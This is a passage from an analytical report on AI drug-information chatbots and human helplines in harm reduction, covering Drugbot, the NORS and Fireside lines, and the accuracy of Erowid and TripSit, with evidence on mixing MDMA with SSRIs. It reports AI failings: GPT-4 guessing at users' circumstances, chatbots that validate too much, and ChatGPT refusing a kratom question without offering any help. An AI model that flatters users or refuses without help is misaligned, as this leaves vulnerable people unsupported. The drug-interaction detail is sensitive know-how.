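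For drug names, this preference for agreement can rank the wrong drug higher. First place in the exact-term search protects the right record less than the product-code paper suggests. If the clonazolam page comes 1st by exact term and 40th by meaning, it scores 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.0264. A clonazepam page that comes 5th in both, because it shares the question's other words, scores 2/65 = 0.0308 and ranks above it. A developer can guard against this by converting slang and brand names to standard ones, then discarding any passage that doesn't name the drug in the question.

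Finally, the software gives the model its instructions, the question and the top passages, and the model writes the answer. Wang and colleagues passed on only three passages. When the model receives so few, Galat and Rizoiu's figure of 99.3% is less reassuring, because their merged search found only 68.7% of the relevant documents in its first ten results. Some systems use another model to re-sort the list before this step, but all four that Galat and Rizoiu tried made the first ten results worse, by 3% to 24%.

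None of these steps checks whether a passage is true. The searches find text that resembles the question, and the model can still misread that text or add something from memory. In Wang and colleagues' tests, retrieval made most models more accurate on most kinds of question, but they were still far from reliable on amounts.

### Drugbot

Drugbot is a working example of the approach. Substancy developed it with harm reduction professionals in summer 2023, at first for professionals only, and released an early public version that December. According to Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?*, a moderator pinned it in the subreddit r/Drugs, and users' comments there and in the tool itself shaped later versions. Cranstoun, a British charity that runs drug and alcohol services, later launched it across the UK for adults.

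Drugbot uses one model to sort each question into a category, such as dosage or method of use, and then answers from its database. Cranstoun says the chat also links to the original sources, so readers can check an answer they doubt. A filter picks up questions about activities such as buying drugs. Drugbot suggests human help when it detects signs of overdose risk, wounds or first-time injecting.

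Filter also reports that Drugbot does not independently give medical detox guidance. Yet when TalkingDrugs' reporter asked about tapering off heroin, Drugbot gave some initial advice and recommended organisations to contact. The two accounts may describe different versions of Drugbot or define detox guidance differently. In the same test, when told that someone was struggling to breathe, Drugbot suggested contacting the emergency services.

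Before the UK launch, Drugbot answered more than 20,000 questions in a pilot. Cranstoun's *AI Meets Harm Reduction* says that drug service experts rigorously checked the responses and that developers were pleased with the accuracy. It gives no error rate and doesn't say how the experts decided whether an answer was wrong, so an outsider can't compare Drugbot's accuracy with other assistants'.

In *Screen time*, an article in Drink and Drugs News, four people who work on the project report that Drugbot later answered more than 20,000 messages in ten months. By then it was receiving about 100 a day, too many for the team to read them all. A panel of harm reduction experts scores a selection of anonymous conversations, but the article doesn't give the scores. Its statement that mistakes are "few and far between" is based on the transcripts someone reviewed and the feedback users chose to send.

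In the one mistake the team describes in detail, Drugbot treated swallowing anabolic steroids as less harmful than injecting them, as is true of many other drugs, and missed the danger that swallowed steroids pose to the liver. Its library had too little on the subject, so it generalised from other drugs. The team set Drugbot to refuse all questions about anabolic steroids until it had more information and had passed thorough testing. This is the accountability Tudor and Ezquerra-Romano ask for, but it leaves steroid users without answers in the meantime.

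Toxibot, an Argentine WhatsApp service, gives people a mix of reviewed and unreviewed information. About 30,000 people used it in its first year. It provides drug-checking results and material from established Spanish-language harm reduction groups, but it also passes questions to a version of ChatGPT adapted for harm reduction. TalkingDrugs reports that the association behind Toxibot warns users that it doesn't control this version's replies.

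Drugbot's makers are working on a closer link to drug checking, and plan to use results from WEDINOS, a Welsh testing service, to warn people about what is circulating nearby. If a sample sold as the stimulant 3-MMC turned out to be 4-CMC, people in the area who asked about 3-MMC would hear about it. This would address a problem that no substance page can solve, which is that people may not have the drug they think they have. However, test results from other samples couldn't confirm what is in a particular person's pill.

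Neither Cranstoun nor Substancy appears to have published any measure of whether Drugbot prevents overdoses, hospital visits or other harm. They report use instead. Cranstoun says Drugbot supported more than 6,000 people in its first year, and people had opened its service finder 735 times between August and the ten-month report. Those openings don't show whether anyone reached a service, and some people might have found one anyway. *Screen time* begins with an invented concert-goer who asks about taking MDMA on top of cocaine. Drugbot tells her that the safest option is not to take the pill, then explains how to lower the risk if she does. She follows some of the advice and then finds that she has no water, but a count of messages would show only that her question was answered.

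Even a well-run library lacks entries for some drugs. Drugbot's team says that peptides, orphines (a family of synthetic opioids) and relatives of the sedative Quaalude are increasingly popular, but that very little credible information about them is available. If someone has taken one of these and asks about adding another sedative, the search will still return its three closest passages, which will be about something else. The assistant needs an instruction to say that the library has no entry for the drug, that a missing entry is not evidence of safety, and that the person should not add the second sedative and should call a poison centre now.

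## The case for handing the question to people

Some people in harm reduction conclude that a person should handle the risky part of a drug question, because a person can ask questions back, notice when someone is getting worse and bear responsibility for the advice. For example, a phone operator who hears a caller's speech slur after two sedatives can ask what else they took. The caller may then stop replying, in which case the operator can send an ambulance, while a chatbot usually just waits for the next message.

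### What a person adds

Lana Durjava, communications lead at the International Network of People Who Use Drugs, told Filter that bad advice can kill someone who uses drugs, while someone who asks for a pancake recipe risks very little. She thinks that AI pools many sources into conclusions too general for one person's circumstances, and that it is "not capable of feeling responsibility" for the consequences. She accepts AI in harm reduction but wants people to supervise it, with "some discreet human vetting" of its replies, and wants people who use drugs to take part at every stage from planning to evaluation.

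A devoted volunteer can be badly wrong about a drug. Feeling responsible makes more difference to what people do afterwards. Canada's National Overdose Response Service (NORS) is a phone line whose operators have used drugs themselves. Viste, Rioux and colleagues (2023), in *Association of drug overdoses and user characteristics*, report that operators followed up every overdose to support the caller and find out how it had ended. The developer of a general AI assistant seldom learns whether a user survived.

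Joshua White, who founded the Fireside Project, an American peer-support line for people taking psychedelics, worries more about tone. In *ChatGPT’s Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen’s Overdose*, an article for the magazine DoubleBlind, Virdi quotes him as saying that chatbots "are designed to endlessly validate". White says validation is often useful in harm reduction but sometimes dangerous, and that a human can sense which situation they are in. Phoenix Mohawk Kellye, a harm reduction educator, told Virdi that 18 months of contact with a real person could have saved Sam Nelson, though nobody can check that. Kellye also called it a misconception that harm reduction workers can safely give dosing advice, so people whom an assistant refers to them shouldn't expect to get the dose the assistant withheld.

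Some evidence supports the claim that people are better at asking follow-up questions. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) examined GPT-4's replies to people seeking support online and found that the model guessed at details of their drug use, their access to services and their interest in recovery instead of asking. In one case it wrote a detailed tapering plan based on such guesses. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and developers can train a model to ask questions, so this part of the argument may not last.

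People have a stronger advantage in noticing when someone is getting worse, though much of it comes from the communication channel. Like a chatbot, a volunteer in a text chat can't hear slurred speech, and a phone operator can't see whether the caller's lips are turning blue. But an operator at NORS has the caller's location and an agreed plan for sending help, which a general chatbot usually lacks.

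Peer workers also object to the way language models talk. In *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026), peer specialists, who draw on their own experience of mental illness or addiction, said that a model can bring a clinical manner into a relationship meant to be equal. One warned that a term like "suicidal ideation" can upset people and cause them to disengage. A service user described models as "collecting bits and pieces and putting you in a category". The concern was greatest in a crisis, when an assistant also has the least time to re-engage someone.

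### Three places to send someone

The sedative question should usually go to a poison centre, or to the ambulance service if the person is hard to wake or breathing slowly. Poison centre staff ask what the person took, how much and when, and judge whether they can stay at home. Only an ambulance crew can support someone's breathing. These services offer little company, and some people avoid them because they fear the police will come too.

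Peer lines and chats have more time. Fireside's volunteers train for 50 hours and talk people through a frightening experience or its aftermath. At NORS, an operator stays on the phone while someone uses drugs alone, and calls a nearby friend or an ambulance if the caller stops responding. TripSit runs a live chat alongside its combination chart. Peers are seldom toxicologists, so they are the wrong people to decide whether two particular sedatives are safe together. NORS had to redirect seven callers who needed poison control.

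An open forum is a poor place to send someone in immediate danger. *Critical Challenges in Content Moderation for People Who Use Drugs (PWUD)* (Wang, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with seven moderators from three drug subreddits and on the moderation logs of the largest, which had over a million subscribers. The moderators restrict short posts and questions that a search could answer, so that longer discussions don't get buried. "Can I take these together?" fits that description. At least one moderator uses automatic replies to send people to Erowid and TripSit, so an assistant that refers the sedative question to a forum may just send the person to a chart it could have shown them at the start.

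A forum can still offer warnings from several people, which a single helper can't. One moderator used to remove any post about combining opioids with benzodiazepines or alcohol, but came to think that leaving it up might work better. Several strangers saying that the mixture is a bad idea may persuade the poster more than one removal notice. But replies take hours, and their usefulness depends on who responds and whether they are right. A forum therefore suits someone planning for next month much better than someone who has already taken the first pill.

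### How well peer lines work

Pleet, White and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing the Harms of Nonclinical Psychedelics Use Through a Peer-Support Telephone Helpline*, evaluated Fireside. White is both the line's founder and an author of the study. Between April 2021 and September 2022, Fireside texted a survey to 4,047 callers a day after they rang, and 848 replied, or about 21%. (The abstract gives the number as 884, apparently a slip.) Of those who replied:

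- 65.9% said the conversation had calmed them from psychological distress
- 29.3% said they might otherwise have come to physical or emotional harm
- 12.5% said they might otherwise have called 911
- 10.8% said they might otherwise have gone to an emergency room

Satisfied callers are probably more likely to answer a survey. If the line helped no one who skipped the survey, the share of callers it may have kept from harm falls from 29.3% to about 6%. That would still be worthwhile for a free service, but the figure relies on callers' guesses about what would have happened without the line, and there was no comparison group.

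The result on 911 calls is hard to interpret. Pleet and colleagues treat an avoided call as a reduced burden on emergency services. That is often fair for psychedelics, because the usual dangers are panic and confusion, and overdose is much rarer. But if someone has combined two sedatives, a conversation that calms them out of calling an ambulance could kill them. The researchers couldn't link survey answers to the volunteers' call logs, so they couldn't check whether any of the avoided 911 calls should have been made.

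NORS is the more relevant case because it deals with drugs that stop people breathing. Viste and colleagues reviewed operators' logs of 6,528 completed calls between December 2020 and April 2023. About 61% were from people who wanted someone on the line while they used drugs, and 26% were for mental health or peer support. In 77 calls, an ambulance crew or a nearby contact responded in person to an overdose. Operators handled another 24 overdoses by coaching the caller to breathe. They recorded no deaths, and only three call-outs were false alarms.

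Those are good results, but the study has no comparison group either, and some of the 77 might have survived alone. In *Virtual overdose monitoring services/mobile overdose response services*, Rioux, Enns and Ghosh (2023) set out to estimate how many deaths such services may have averted, but acknowledged that relatively little was known about whether they reduce overdose deaths. The line also reached only 455 people in more than two years, and a few of them called a great many times. Most used opioids. Callers mentioned depressants such as benzodiazepines or alcohol in just 38 calls, one of which involved an overdose, so the study provides almost no evidence about the sedative question.

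*Implementing Canada's first national virtual phone based overdose prevention service* suggests that a phone line can reach people who have nowhere else to go. Of 331 NORS clients, 57.7% had no access to a physical supervised consumption site, where staff watch over people as they use drugs. Another 29.9% couldn't use one because of its hours or because it didn't cater for the way they took the drug.

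### What practitioners would leave to people

Kaixuan Wang of the University of St Andrews led the moderator interviews and the HRIPBench tests. Wang, Jacques and colleagues (2025) also held a workshop on where AI fits in harm reduction, described in *Positioning AI Tools to Support Online Harm Reduction Practice*, with academics, harm reduction practitioners and one moderator of an online community. The workshop did not include people who use drugs as a separate group, though some participants may have had that experience.

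The workshop gave AI the job of providing information, which it could do quickly, in many languages and perhaps with less stigma than existing sources. A system would have to follow harm reduction principles, understand a person's context, communicate well and keep within clearly defined limits. Experts and people who use drugs would help to design it. These conditions leave people to decide what the system may do, though they don't require assistants to hand every risky question to a person.

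One moderator wanted software to rank posts by urgency, catching obvious spam and flagging posts about drug interactions for a person to review. The sedative question would then go to a person. Another hoped AI could make the automatic messages relevant enough for people to read. The researchers had suggested using language models, so these views are reactions to that idea, and they come from a group of seven moderators.

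Wang later built a prototype that expert moderators judged more effective than Reddit's existing automated tools (Wang, 2026, *AI applications in supporting online vulnerable communities*, doctoral thesis). Those tools were easy to improve on, since they mostly match keywords, and one had removed a question about blood tests because it resembled a forbidden topic. The thesis still concludes that current models need clear limits and structured human oversight.

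Drugbot's makers write in Drink and Drugs News that they think the tool works best when a professional looks something up and decides what to raise with the client face to face. The professional stays in charge, and the client never has to decide whether to trust a chatbot. This arrangement only helps people who already have a professional to talk to.

Human vetting can take several forms, and some require far more work than others. Drugbot's team already receives more messages than it can read. For a chatbot with tens of millions of users, requiring a person to approve every health answer before it went out would amount to a ban, because nobody could keep up. People could, however, write the emergency advice in advance, audit samples of conversations and take over the few that look dangerous. Durjava's "discreet" vetting is compatible with that approach.

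### When nobody answers

Volunteers have jobs and need sleep, so they can't always be available. The three subreddits in the moderator study had 18 moderators between them, 14 of whom had been visibly active in the previous month. One moderator said that recruits had to be active at least four days a week and know something about drugs and harm reduction, which not many volunteers can offer. An early Ontario phone line kept up with its calls partly because there were so few; *Determining the feasibility for an overdose prevention line to support substance users* warns that this could change if demand grew. Wang's thesis objects that online communities have inconsistent coverage and that delays can be fatal.

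The hours when help is scarce may also be more dangerous. In the NORS data, 2.1% of calls between midnight and six in the morning involved an overdose that needed someone to intervene in person, compared with 1.1% at other times, though the difference could be due to chance. Sam Nelson sent ChatGPT his question about Xanax at 12:21 a.m. According to Filter, he had already told his mother about his drug use and gone to a clinic, where they agreed on a plan, the day before she found him dead.

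Nelson's first recorded exchange with ChatGPT about drugs, in November 2023, shows how little a referral alone can achieve. He asked about kratom and said he wanted to avoid an overdose. ChatGPT declined and told him to see a health care professional, but gave him no number to call and nothing to do in the meantime. He wrote, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the tab.

Some people still prefer to talk to a machine. White, despite his doubts, told Virdi that someone with extreme social anxiety might find it comforting. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer based on a cross-sector workshop, also warns that an AI system may harm a person in crisis by cutting off the conversation when it could have helped, because doing so abandons them. The primer is about suicide, but a frightened person who has mixed two drugs is in much the same position if the chat ends.

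Supporters of handing the question to people reasonably reply that the assistant can give the first safety steps while it refers the person on. Paige Hoe, who leads innovation work at Cranstoun, told Filter that Drugbot is "the doorway, not the destination". For the sedative question, the assistant would first tell the person not to take the second drug or any alcohol, and to get someone to stay with them. It would say that an ambulance should be called at once if the person's breathing is slow, their lips are blue or they are hard to wake, and that a companion should roll them onto their side if they are unresponsive but still breathing. Then it would give the poison centre's number, ask what else they had taken and keep answering until they had reached someone.

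This reply concedes that the assistant now has to be right about the first steps. But those steps are few, they hardly vary between sedatives, and clinicians and peers can write them in advance. Someone who can ask questions and act on the answers still makes the judgement about this person and these pills. The person might not ring the number, or the number might be wrong, but those are separate problems.

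The hardest case is someone who won't ring anyone, perhaps because they are afraid of the police. *Predictors of overdose response hotline use* describes "virtual spotting", in which people who use drugs ask a contact to watch over them remotely and send help if they stop responding. The hotlines grew out of this practice, and an assistant can suggest it. A friend who stays on a video call, knows the address and has agreed when to ring for an ambulance can do much of what a NORS operator does.

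## How accurate the curated drug sites are

Forum moderators who send people to Erowid and developers who build libraries from PsychonautWiki assume that these sites are mostly right. Someone checking a page on a licensed medicine could compare it with clinical trials. But many of the substances on these sites have never been through a trial, so the checker first has to decide what counts as a correct answer.

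### What "accurate" can mean

The strictest test of a drug page is whether it agrees with clinical studies, in which researchers know what each volunteer took and measure the effects. Such studies exist for MDMA (sold as ecstasy), LSD and a few other drugs, but not for most new psychoactive substances (NPS). Even a page that matches the studies exactly can mislead, because the volunteers were screened for health problems and took a pure drug with a doctor nearby, while the reader may have a heart condition or be taking a counterfeit pill.

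Pharmacology provides more evidence for checking these sites. Laboratories can quickly measure how strongly a new drug acts on receptors and transporters, the proteins through which it affects nerve cells. If a site calls a drug a stimulant but laboratory tests show that it acts like a psychedelic, the site is probably wrong. But tests on cells can't show whether a drug will make someone overheat or stop breathing, so they are better at identifying the type of drug than predicting what it will do to a person.

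Comparing the sites with one another is the easiest way to check their accuracy, but it provides the weakest evidence. TripSit describes its factsheets as summaries of data from multiple sources, including websites. A TripSit page may therefore match an Erowid page because an editor at one site read the other, so their agreement could reflect a shared mistake.

Professional references are hard to check for similar reasons. In *Evaluation of drug information resources*, Beckett, Martin and colleagues (2020) assessed seven of them on interactions between medicines and drugs of abuse. They looked at scope (whether a reference had an entry at all), completeness and consistency. These are sensible measures when there is no agreed set of right answers, but a reference could do well on all three and still be wrong.

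A site's advice needs a different test from its facts, because a page can describe a drug correctly and still give dangerous advice to a reader in trouble. The best-known check of these sites focused on their advice.

### The letter in the New England Journal of Medicine

In an August 2001 letter, Edward Boyer, Michael Shannon and Patricia Hibberd of Children's Hospital in Boston described their survey of seven "partisan" websites, their term for sites that spread information about illicit drugs, including Erowid. Experts who didn't know where the information came from found potentially harmful recommendations for managing the adverse effects of drugs on all seven sites.

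The experts largely agreed with one another. Boyer and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.81, which measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two experts each mark half of all passages as harmful. If they were guessing, they would still agree on about half of the passages. To reach a kappa of 0.81, they would have to agree on 90.5%, because (0.905 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.81. This is a high score, since chance alone gives 0 and complete agreement gives 1. It means the experts applied much the same standard, but that standard could be wrong, for example if both learned it from a textbook with mistakes.

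The main finding also doesn't show how often each site was wrong or how badly, which a developer choosing sources would want to know. A site with one dangerous paragraph among thousands of pages would count the same as a site that was dangerous throughout. The finding is still serious for readers in an emergency, because the dangerous paragraph may be the only one they need.

Boyer and colleagues also complained that government sites seldom appeared in searches for drug names. In their last two searches, the top ten results included eight partisan sites and no federal ones. This low visibility gave the partisan sites' mistakes more influence.

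Other early reviewers were more favorable, but they checked different things. Bogenschutz (2000), in *Drug information libraries on the Internet*, found selected sites "largely accurate" about the effects of drugs and the plants and other organisms they come from. This doesn't contradict the letter, because a site can be right about what a drug does and still be wrong about how to treat a bad reaction. Halpern and Pope (2001), in *Hallucinogens on the Internet*, went through 81 sites in 300 minutes, an average of less than four minutes each. They noted a few correct facts, including Erowid's figure for the mescaline content of a cactus, but described the information overall as unchecked for accuracy.

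### Erowid's reply

Erowid sent the journal a response, but the editors declined to print it, citing lack of space. Erowid published it that December, along with a longer commentary, in *Web Sites with Misinformation about Illicit Drugs* (Erowid, 2001). The commentary disputed a statistic about students and a piece of medical advice.

The statistic came from a survey of 94 college students and 74 first-year medical students. Boyer and colleagues reported that 24% of the college students used the internet to look up illicit drugs, and that 27% of internet-using college students said this made them more likely to use drugs. Erowid went back to the survey and found that another 27% of the college students who had looked up drugs said the information made them less likely to use drugs. The letter left that out, which would have given its readers a false impression.

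Erowid then said that 9% of all the students who had looked up drugs felt encouraged and 19% felt discouraged, but its own figures don't support this. About 23 college students and 10 medical students had looked up drugs. If 27% of the college students and none of the medical students felt encouraged, that is about six of 33, or 18%, twice Erowid's total. By the same arithmetic, about seven students, or 21%, felt discouraged. The two sides were arguing over a difference of roughly one student, and nobody followed up to see what the students did.

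Erowid's reply didn't address most of the letter's main finding. It defended one recommendation, which it took to be Boyer's primary criticism of the site, but didn't discuss the other advice that the experts had marked as harmful. Erowid said it kept its archive reliable through literature reviews, expert critiques, interviews with users and input from readers. Those are good practices, but they don't show how accurate the archive is. Erowid also reported that the journal's editors had cut the original 30-page article to two pages, which may have removed details that would have settled some of these questions.

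### MDMA with SSRI antidepressants

The disputed advice concerned taking MDMA with SSRIs, widely prescribed antidepressants such as fluoxetine (Prozac) and citalopram. MDMA makes nerve cells release serotonin, a chemical messenger, and SSRIs also act on serotonin, so taking both might seem likely to cause serotonin syndrome. This reaction to too much serotonin can cause a very high temperature, rigid muscles, seizures and death.

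Boyer and colleagues warned that combining drugs like MDMA with SSRIs or MAOIs, an older class of antidepressants, "has led to serotonin syndrome in selected patients". The warning covers two quite different combinations. MDMA gets into nerve cells through the serotonin transporter and pushes serotonin out through it. An SSRI blocks that transporter, so in theory less MDMA gets in and less serotonin comes out. An MAOI stops the body from breaking serotonin down, so the serotonin that MDMA releases builds up. That combination can kill, and Erowid agreed that it was dangerous.

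Boyer and colleagues had objected to a comment on Erowid that taking an SSRI after MDMA might reduce the risk of damage to nerve cells. Erowid defended the comment by citing published papers, experiments on rodents and dozens of unpublished reports from users, none of which involved serotonin syndrome. It also cited a clinical study in which volunteers took citalopram and then MDMA. Their heart rate and blood pressure rose less than with MDMA alone, and the researchers saw no sign of added medical risk. Erowid acknowledged one published case of a different adverse reaction and accepted that the practice might increase other risks.

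This evidence doesn't quite support Erowid's comment, which was about taking the antidepressant after MDMA. The volunteers took the antidepressant first, so it could block the transporter before the MDMA arrived. Another weakness is that the unpublished reports can't include accounts from people who died of a combination.

Later research has mostly moved closer to Erowid's position on serotonin syndrome, but has not settled the question. *The Psychedelic Future of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment*, a review of treatments for trauma, reports that the SSRI paroxetine raised the amount of MDMA in volunteers' blood by 30%, because it slows an enzyme that breaks MDMA down, but reduced the rise in blood pressure and heart rate. In case reports, however, the risk of serotonin toxicity and other life-threatening reactions seemed greatest when people took MDMA with drugs that slow this enzyme,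 including paroxetine and fluoxetine. Volunteers in a clinic and patients in an emergency department may differ in their doses, the other drugs they took and their health.

The US Food and Drug Administration has received few reports of serotonin syndrome in MDMA users. In *Reported Cases of Serotonin Syndrome in MDMA Users in FAERS Database*, Makunts, Jerome and colleagues (2022) searched about 16 million reports covering nearly 17 years and found 1,143 that mentioned MDMA. Of these, 20 described serotonin syndrome. Six of the 20 involved an SSRI, and all six also listed drugs other than MDMA and the SSRI. Because reporting is mostly voluntary, the count can't be used to calculate how often MDMA users develop serotonin syndrome.

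Makunts and colleagues also point out that trials of MDMA-assisted therapy have had no cases of serotonin syndrome. But the trials taper participants off SSRIs and similar drugs first, so this is less reassuring for someone still taking an SSRI. The study's main funder was MAPS Public Benefit Corporation, where some of its authors worked on developing MDMA as a treatment.

The newest study, *The impact of antidepressant use on MDMA fatalities* (Rock, Rees and colleagues, 2026), compared 1,328 UK deaths in which toxicologists had found MDMA with 5,312 other drug-related deaths, matched by age and sex. MDMA was not necessarily the cause of death. Toxicologists detected antidepressants in 14.3% of the MDMA deaths and 25.1% of the others. After adjustment for other drugs and for whether the death was intentional, the odds of detecting an antidepressant were about 40% lower in the MDMA deaths,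 and about 37% lower for SSRIs alone.

Rock and colleagues think antidepressants may protect people against MDMA, but there are more ordinary explanations. People on antidepressants may avoid MDMA, or skip their tablets on the day they take it. The study also compared people who died from MDMA with people who died of other drugs, not with people who took MDMA and lived. By the same method, opioids look far more protective, with odds 84% lower. Rock and colleagues dismiss that result as an artefact, because MDMA users are mostly young and relatively few of them take opioids. They add that English doctors prescribe antidepressants to young adults about twice as often as opioids, which weakens the same objection for antidepressants but doesn't remove it. When they looked at prescriptions instead of blood and tissue samples, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

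They also describe a conflicting result from *Concomitant drugs associated with increased mortality for MDMA users* (Cohen, Makunts and colleagues, 2021), which used the American reports. That study linked paroxetine and fluoxetine to a lower risk of death among MDMA users, and citalopram and sertraline to a higher one. In the British data, citalopram and sertraline were the two SSRIs that appeared significantly less often in MDMA deaths. If some SSRIs really carried a lower risk than others, the two studies should agree on which ones.

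The claims in the Erowid comment differ in accuracy. Its claim that serotonin syndrome was not a known risk of taking SSRIs with MDMA has held up fairly well, although it is too strong given the case reports. Its suggestion that an SSRI taken after MDMA might protect nerve cells remains unproven in people. In the laboratory experiments that Rock and colleagues cite, the SSRI was given beforehand, and in one of them the protection had weakened by ten weeks. Boyer and colleagues were right about MAOIs but probably overstated the danger of SSRIs. Checking Erowid against the usual warning of the time would therefore have counted its serotonin syndrome claim as an error, even though that claim was probably closer to the truth than the warning.

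Overstating the risk can also cause harm. Rock and colleagues note that some people stop taking their antidepressant because they fear serotonin syndrome, and stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms or bring depression back. Understating the risk can be worse. Someone who reads that "antidepressants" are fairly safe with MDMA may be taking an MAOI. Someone whose SSRI dulls the effect of MDMA may take more of it, which is dangerous in itself. An assistant asked about this combination needs the name of the medicine before it uses any site's answer. If the person is already hot, rigid or confused, it should tell them to call an ambulance before it discusses the drugs.

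### Doses and laboratory data

Erowid, PsychonautWiki and TripSit all publish doses. The nearest thing to an outside check of these doses is a study by two pharmacologists in Basel, though it had a different aim. *Monoamine Transporter and Receptor Interaction Profiles in Vitro Predict Reported Human Doses* (Luethi and Liechti, 2018) examined whether laboratory tests could predict how much of a new drug people would take. Their laboratory had already tested 75 stimulants and 45 psychedelics in the same way. They took doses from the three websites as they stood in December 2017, as well as from books and other publications, and used the middle of the range listed as common.

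They found a dose for 54 of the stimulants and 35 of the psychedelics, so about a quarter of the drugs were excluded. The excluded drugs may well have been the more obscure ones, for which good information is hardest to find.

They then ranked the drugs by laboratory result and by reported dose, and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The laboratory figures give the concentration at which a drug acts, so a positive correlation means drugs that worked at low concentrations in the dish tended to have low reported doses too.

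| Drugs | Laboratory measure | Rank correlation with reported dose |
|---|---|---|
| 54 stimulants | Blocking the dopamine transporter | 0.60 |
| 54 stimulants | Blocking the noradrenaline transporter | 0.48 |
| 54 stimulants | Blocking the serotonin transporter | −0.41 |
| 35 psychedelics | Binding to the serotonin 2C receptor | 0.69 |
| 35 psychedelics | Binding to the serotonin 2A receptor | 0.62 |
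| 35 psychedelics | Binding to the serotonin 1A receptor | −0.18 (may be chance) |
| 35 psychedelics | Activating the serotonin 2A receptor | −0.08 (may be chance) |
| 31 psychedelics | Activating the serotonin 2B receptor | 0.25 (may be chance) |

These results support the sites' accuracy. If users had invented the doses, or editors had copied them carelessly, the doses would be unlikely to correlate with measurements on human proteins. However, the correlations are moderate. When Luethi and Liechti combined all three transporter measures for the stimulants, the multiple correlation was 0.63, which accounts for about 40% of the variation in reported dose (on a logarithmic scale). The rest could come from errors on the websites or in the laboratory tests, or from factors the tests leave out, such as how well a drug reaches the brain.

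*Pharmacological and Toxicological Investigations of New Psychoactive Substances* (Lüthi, 2018), the doctoral thesis that includes this study, shows how much the tests can leave out (Lüthi is the Swiss spelling of the same author's name). Two closely related psychedelics bound to the serotonin 2A receptor about equally well, but the published dose of one was nearly six times the other's, even though it activated the receptor more readily. A checker with only the laboratory data would have expected similar doses and could easily have marked a correct figure as an error.

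A site can also put drugs in the right order and still list unsafe doses. If it multiplied every dose by ten, the order and the rank correlation would stay the same, but many readers who followed the site would be poisoned. A single bad entry may barely lower the correlation. If a list of 54 drugs matched the laboratory order perfectly and an editor then gave a drug from the middle of the list the highest dose, the correlation would fall only from 1 to 0.97.

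A "common" dose is roughly the amount that people report taking for the effects they want. The amount that would harm a particular person depends on their heart, their liver, their other medicines and what the powder really contains. The tests in this study measured none of those things, and the sites' editors can't know them either.

Luethi and Liechti also compared the reported doses with doses from clinical studies of 17 substances and called them comparable. This is better evidence on the amounts themselves, though they don't define how close a dose had to be to count as comparable. Many of the 17 are familiar drugs such as cocaine, LSD and amphetamine, which the sites had the most information about. They also averaged the sources for each drug, so the study can't show which of Erowid, PsychonautWiki and TripSit was the most accurate, or how often the three disagreed.

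### How TripSit grades combinations

TripSit's combination chart is a grid with the same drugs along both sides. The colour of the square where two drugs meet shows what the website Psychedelic Times calls the anticipated level of risk. TripSit's team assigns these levels by judgement rather than by formula, and most of the pairs have never been tested in a study.

TripSit has changed its grades as it learned more. Its *New Drug Combinations Release* (2015) announced the second version, which split the old "Unsafe" grade into "Caution" and "Unsafe". The split was meant to separate combinations to avoid entirely from those more likely to make someone uncomfortable, with a smaller risk of real harm. TripSit also regraded a few pairs after new research, added notes on why some combinations are dangerous, and asked readers to report mistakes.

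The grades assume a regular dose of each drug, and they can't allow for a third drug, an unusually strong pill or a reader with bad lungs. Some grades also combine risk with whether the drugs strengthen each other's effects. Trippingly's *Drug Interaction Chart*, which reproduces TripSit's chart and definitions, has one "Low Risk" grade for drugs whose combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects, and another for drugs where it isn't. The definition of one of these grades assumes that people use the drugs carefully, and advises more research before combining any drugs. A coloured square on a poster or a one-line summary from an assistant can't include those conditions.

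When TripSit released version 3.0 of the chart, it described it as an "at-a-glance" reference that was never intended to be anyone's only source. It made many corrections and removed some less common drugs from the chart, keeping their details on separate pages. But festival posters and images on other websites can still show an old grade years after TripSit has corrected it.

Software that collects the whole page of that announcement would pick up the comments along with TripSit's own text, and could present both as coming from TripSit. One commenter wrote that they were on the sleeping pill Ambien and finding it confusing, and their spelling suggested that they really were confused. Someone replied that they should lie down, try to nap and would be fine, without asking what else they had taken.

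TripSit has stricter rules for editing its data than for posting comments. In early 2025, anyone could propose a change, but each proposal had to cite a reliable source, and TripSit's team reviewed each one. TripSit counted books, journals, the medical index PubMed and any .edu or .gov website as reliable. The rule is useful but loose, since PubMed lists single case reports alongside large trials. It also applies to changes, so it is unclear how many of the older grades would meet it.

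TripSit was also gathering experience reports on drug combinations. These reports are poor evidence of safety because people who die can't submit them. If a combination killed one person in fifty, the team might receive 49 uneventful reports and no report of the death.

TripSit itself said the chart was overdue for a substantial update. The team planned to add four substances, including lithium and pregabalin, a sedating medicine prescribed for epilepsy and anxiety. Until that update, someone who had taken pregabalin and was wondering about another sedative would not have found pregabalin on the chart.

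### The missing audit

No one appears to have published an outside audit of TripSit's chart or PsychonautWiki, at least in the medical literature. No one seems to have repeated the 2001 survey either, so the only blinded expert assessment of safety advice from any of these sites is 25 years old. Erowid has rewritten and added much since then, and PsychonautWiki and TripSit didn't yet exist. The survey's criticisms are therefore weak evidence about the sites today, as is the absence of newer complaints. Researchers who use TripSit's chart as an answer key for testing assistants are relying on ratings that nobody outside TripSit seems to have checked.

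An audit of the chart would not be especially hard, because Wang and colleagues counted only 261 pairs in it. A panel of toxicologists and experienced harm reduction workers could rate every pair without seeing TripSit's rating. They would need to assess facts and advice separately, and to count false reassurances apart from false alarms. They should test official sources the same way, since clinical databases also give conflicting severity ratings. For many pairs the evidence would only support a rating of "unknown", and the audit should report how often the chart gives those pairs a definite risk rating.

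The sedative question depends less on such an audit than most questions do. The danger of combining drugs that slow breathing is well established, so if a page wrongly called two strong sedatives a low-risk pair, an assistant could catch the mistake by checking almost any toxicology reference. It can't do the same for an unusual pair of new drugs, where TripSit's grade may be the only one published.

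## What forum-mining studies show about detecting new drugs and side effects

Some drugs are so new that no curated site covers them, and the first written mention may be a few forum posts. Researchers have built software to search forums, or "mine" them, for such posts and for reports of side effects that doctors haven't yet reported. This is worth trying because official systems miss most of the harm that medicines do. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* cites an estimate that 78% to 99% of adverse reactions in France went unreported between 1997 and 2002.

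### How a mining study works

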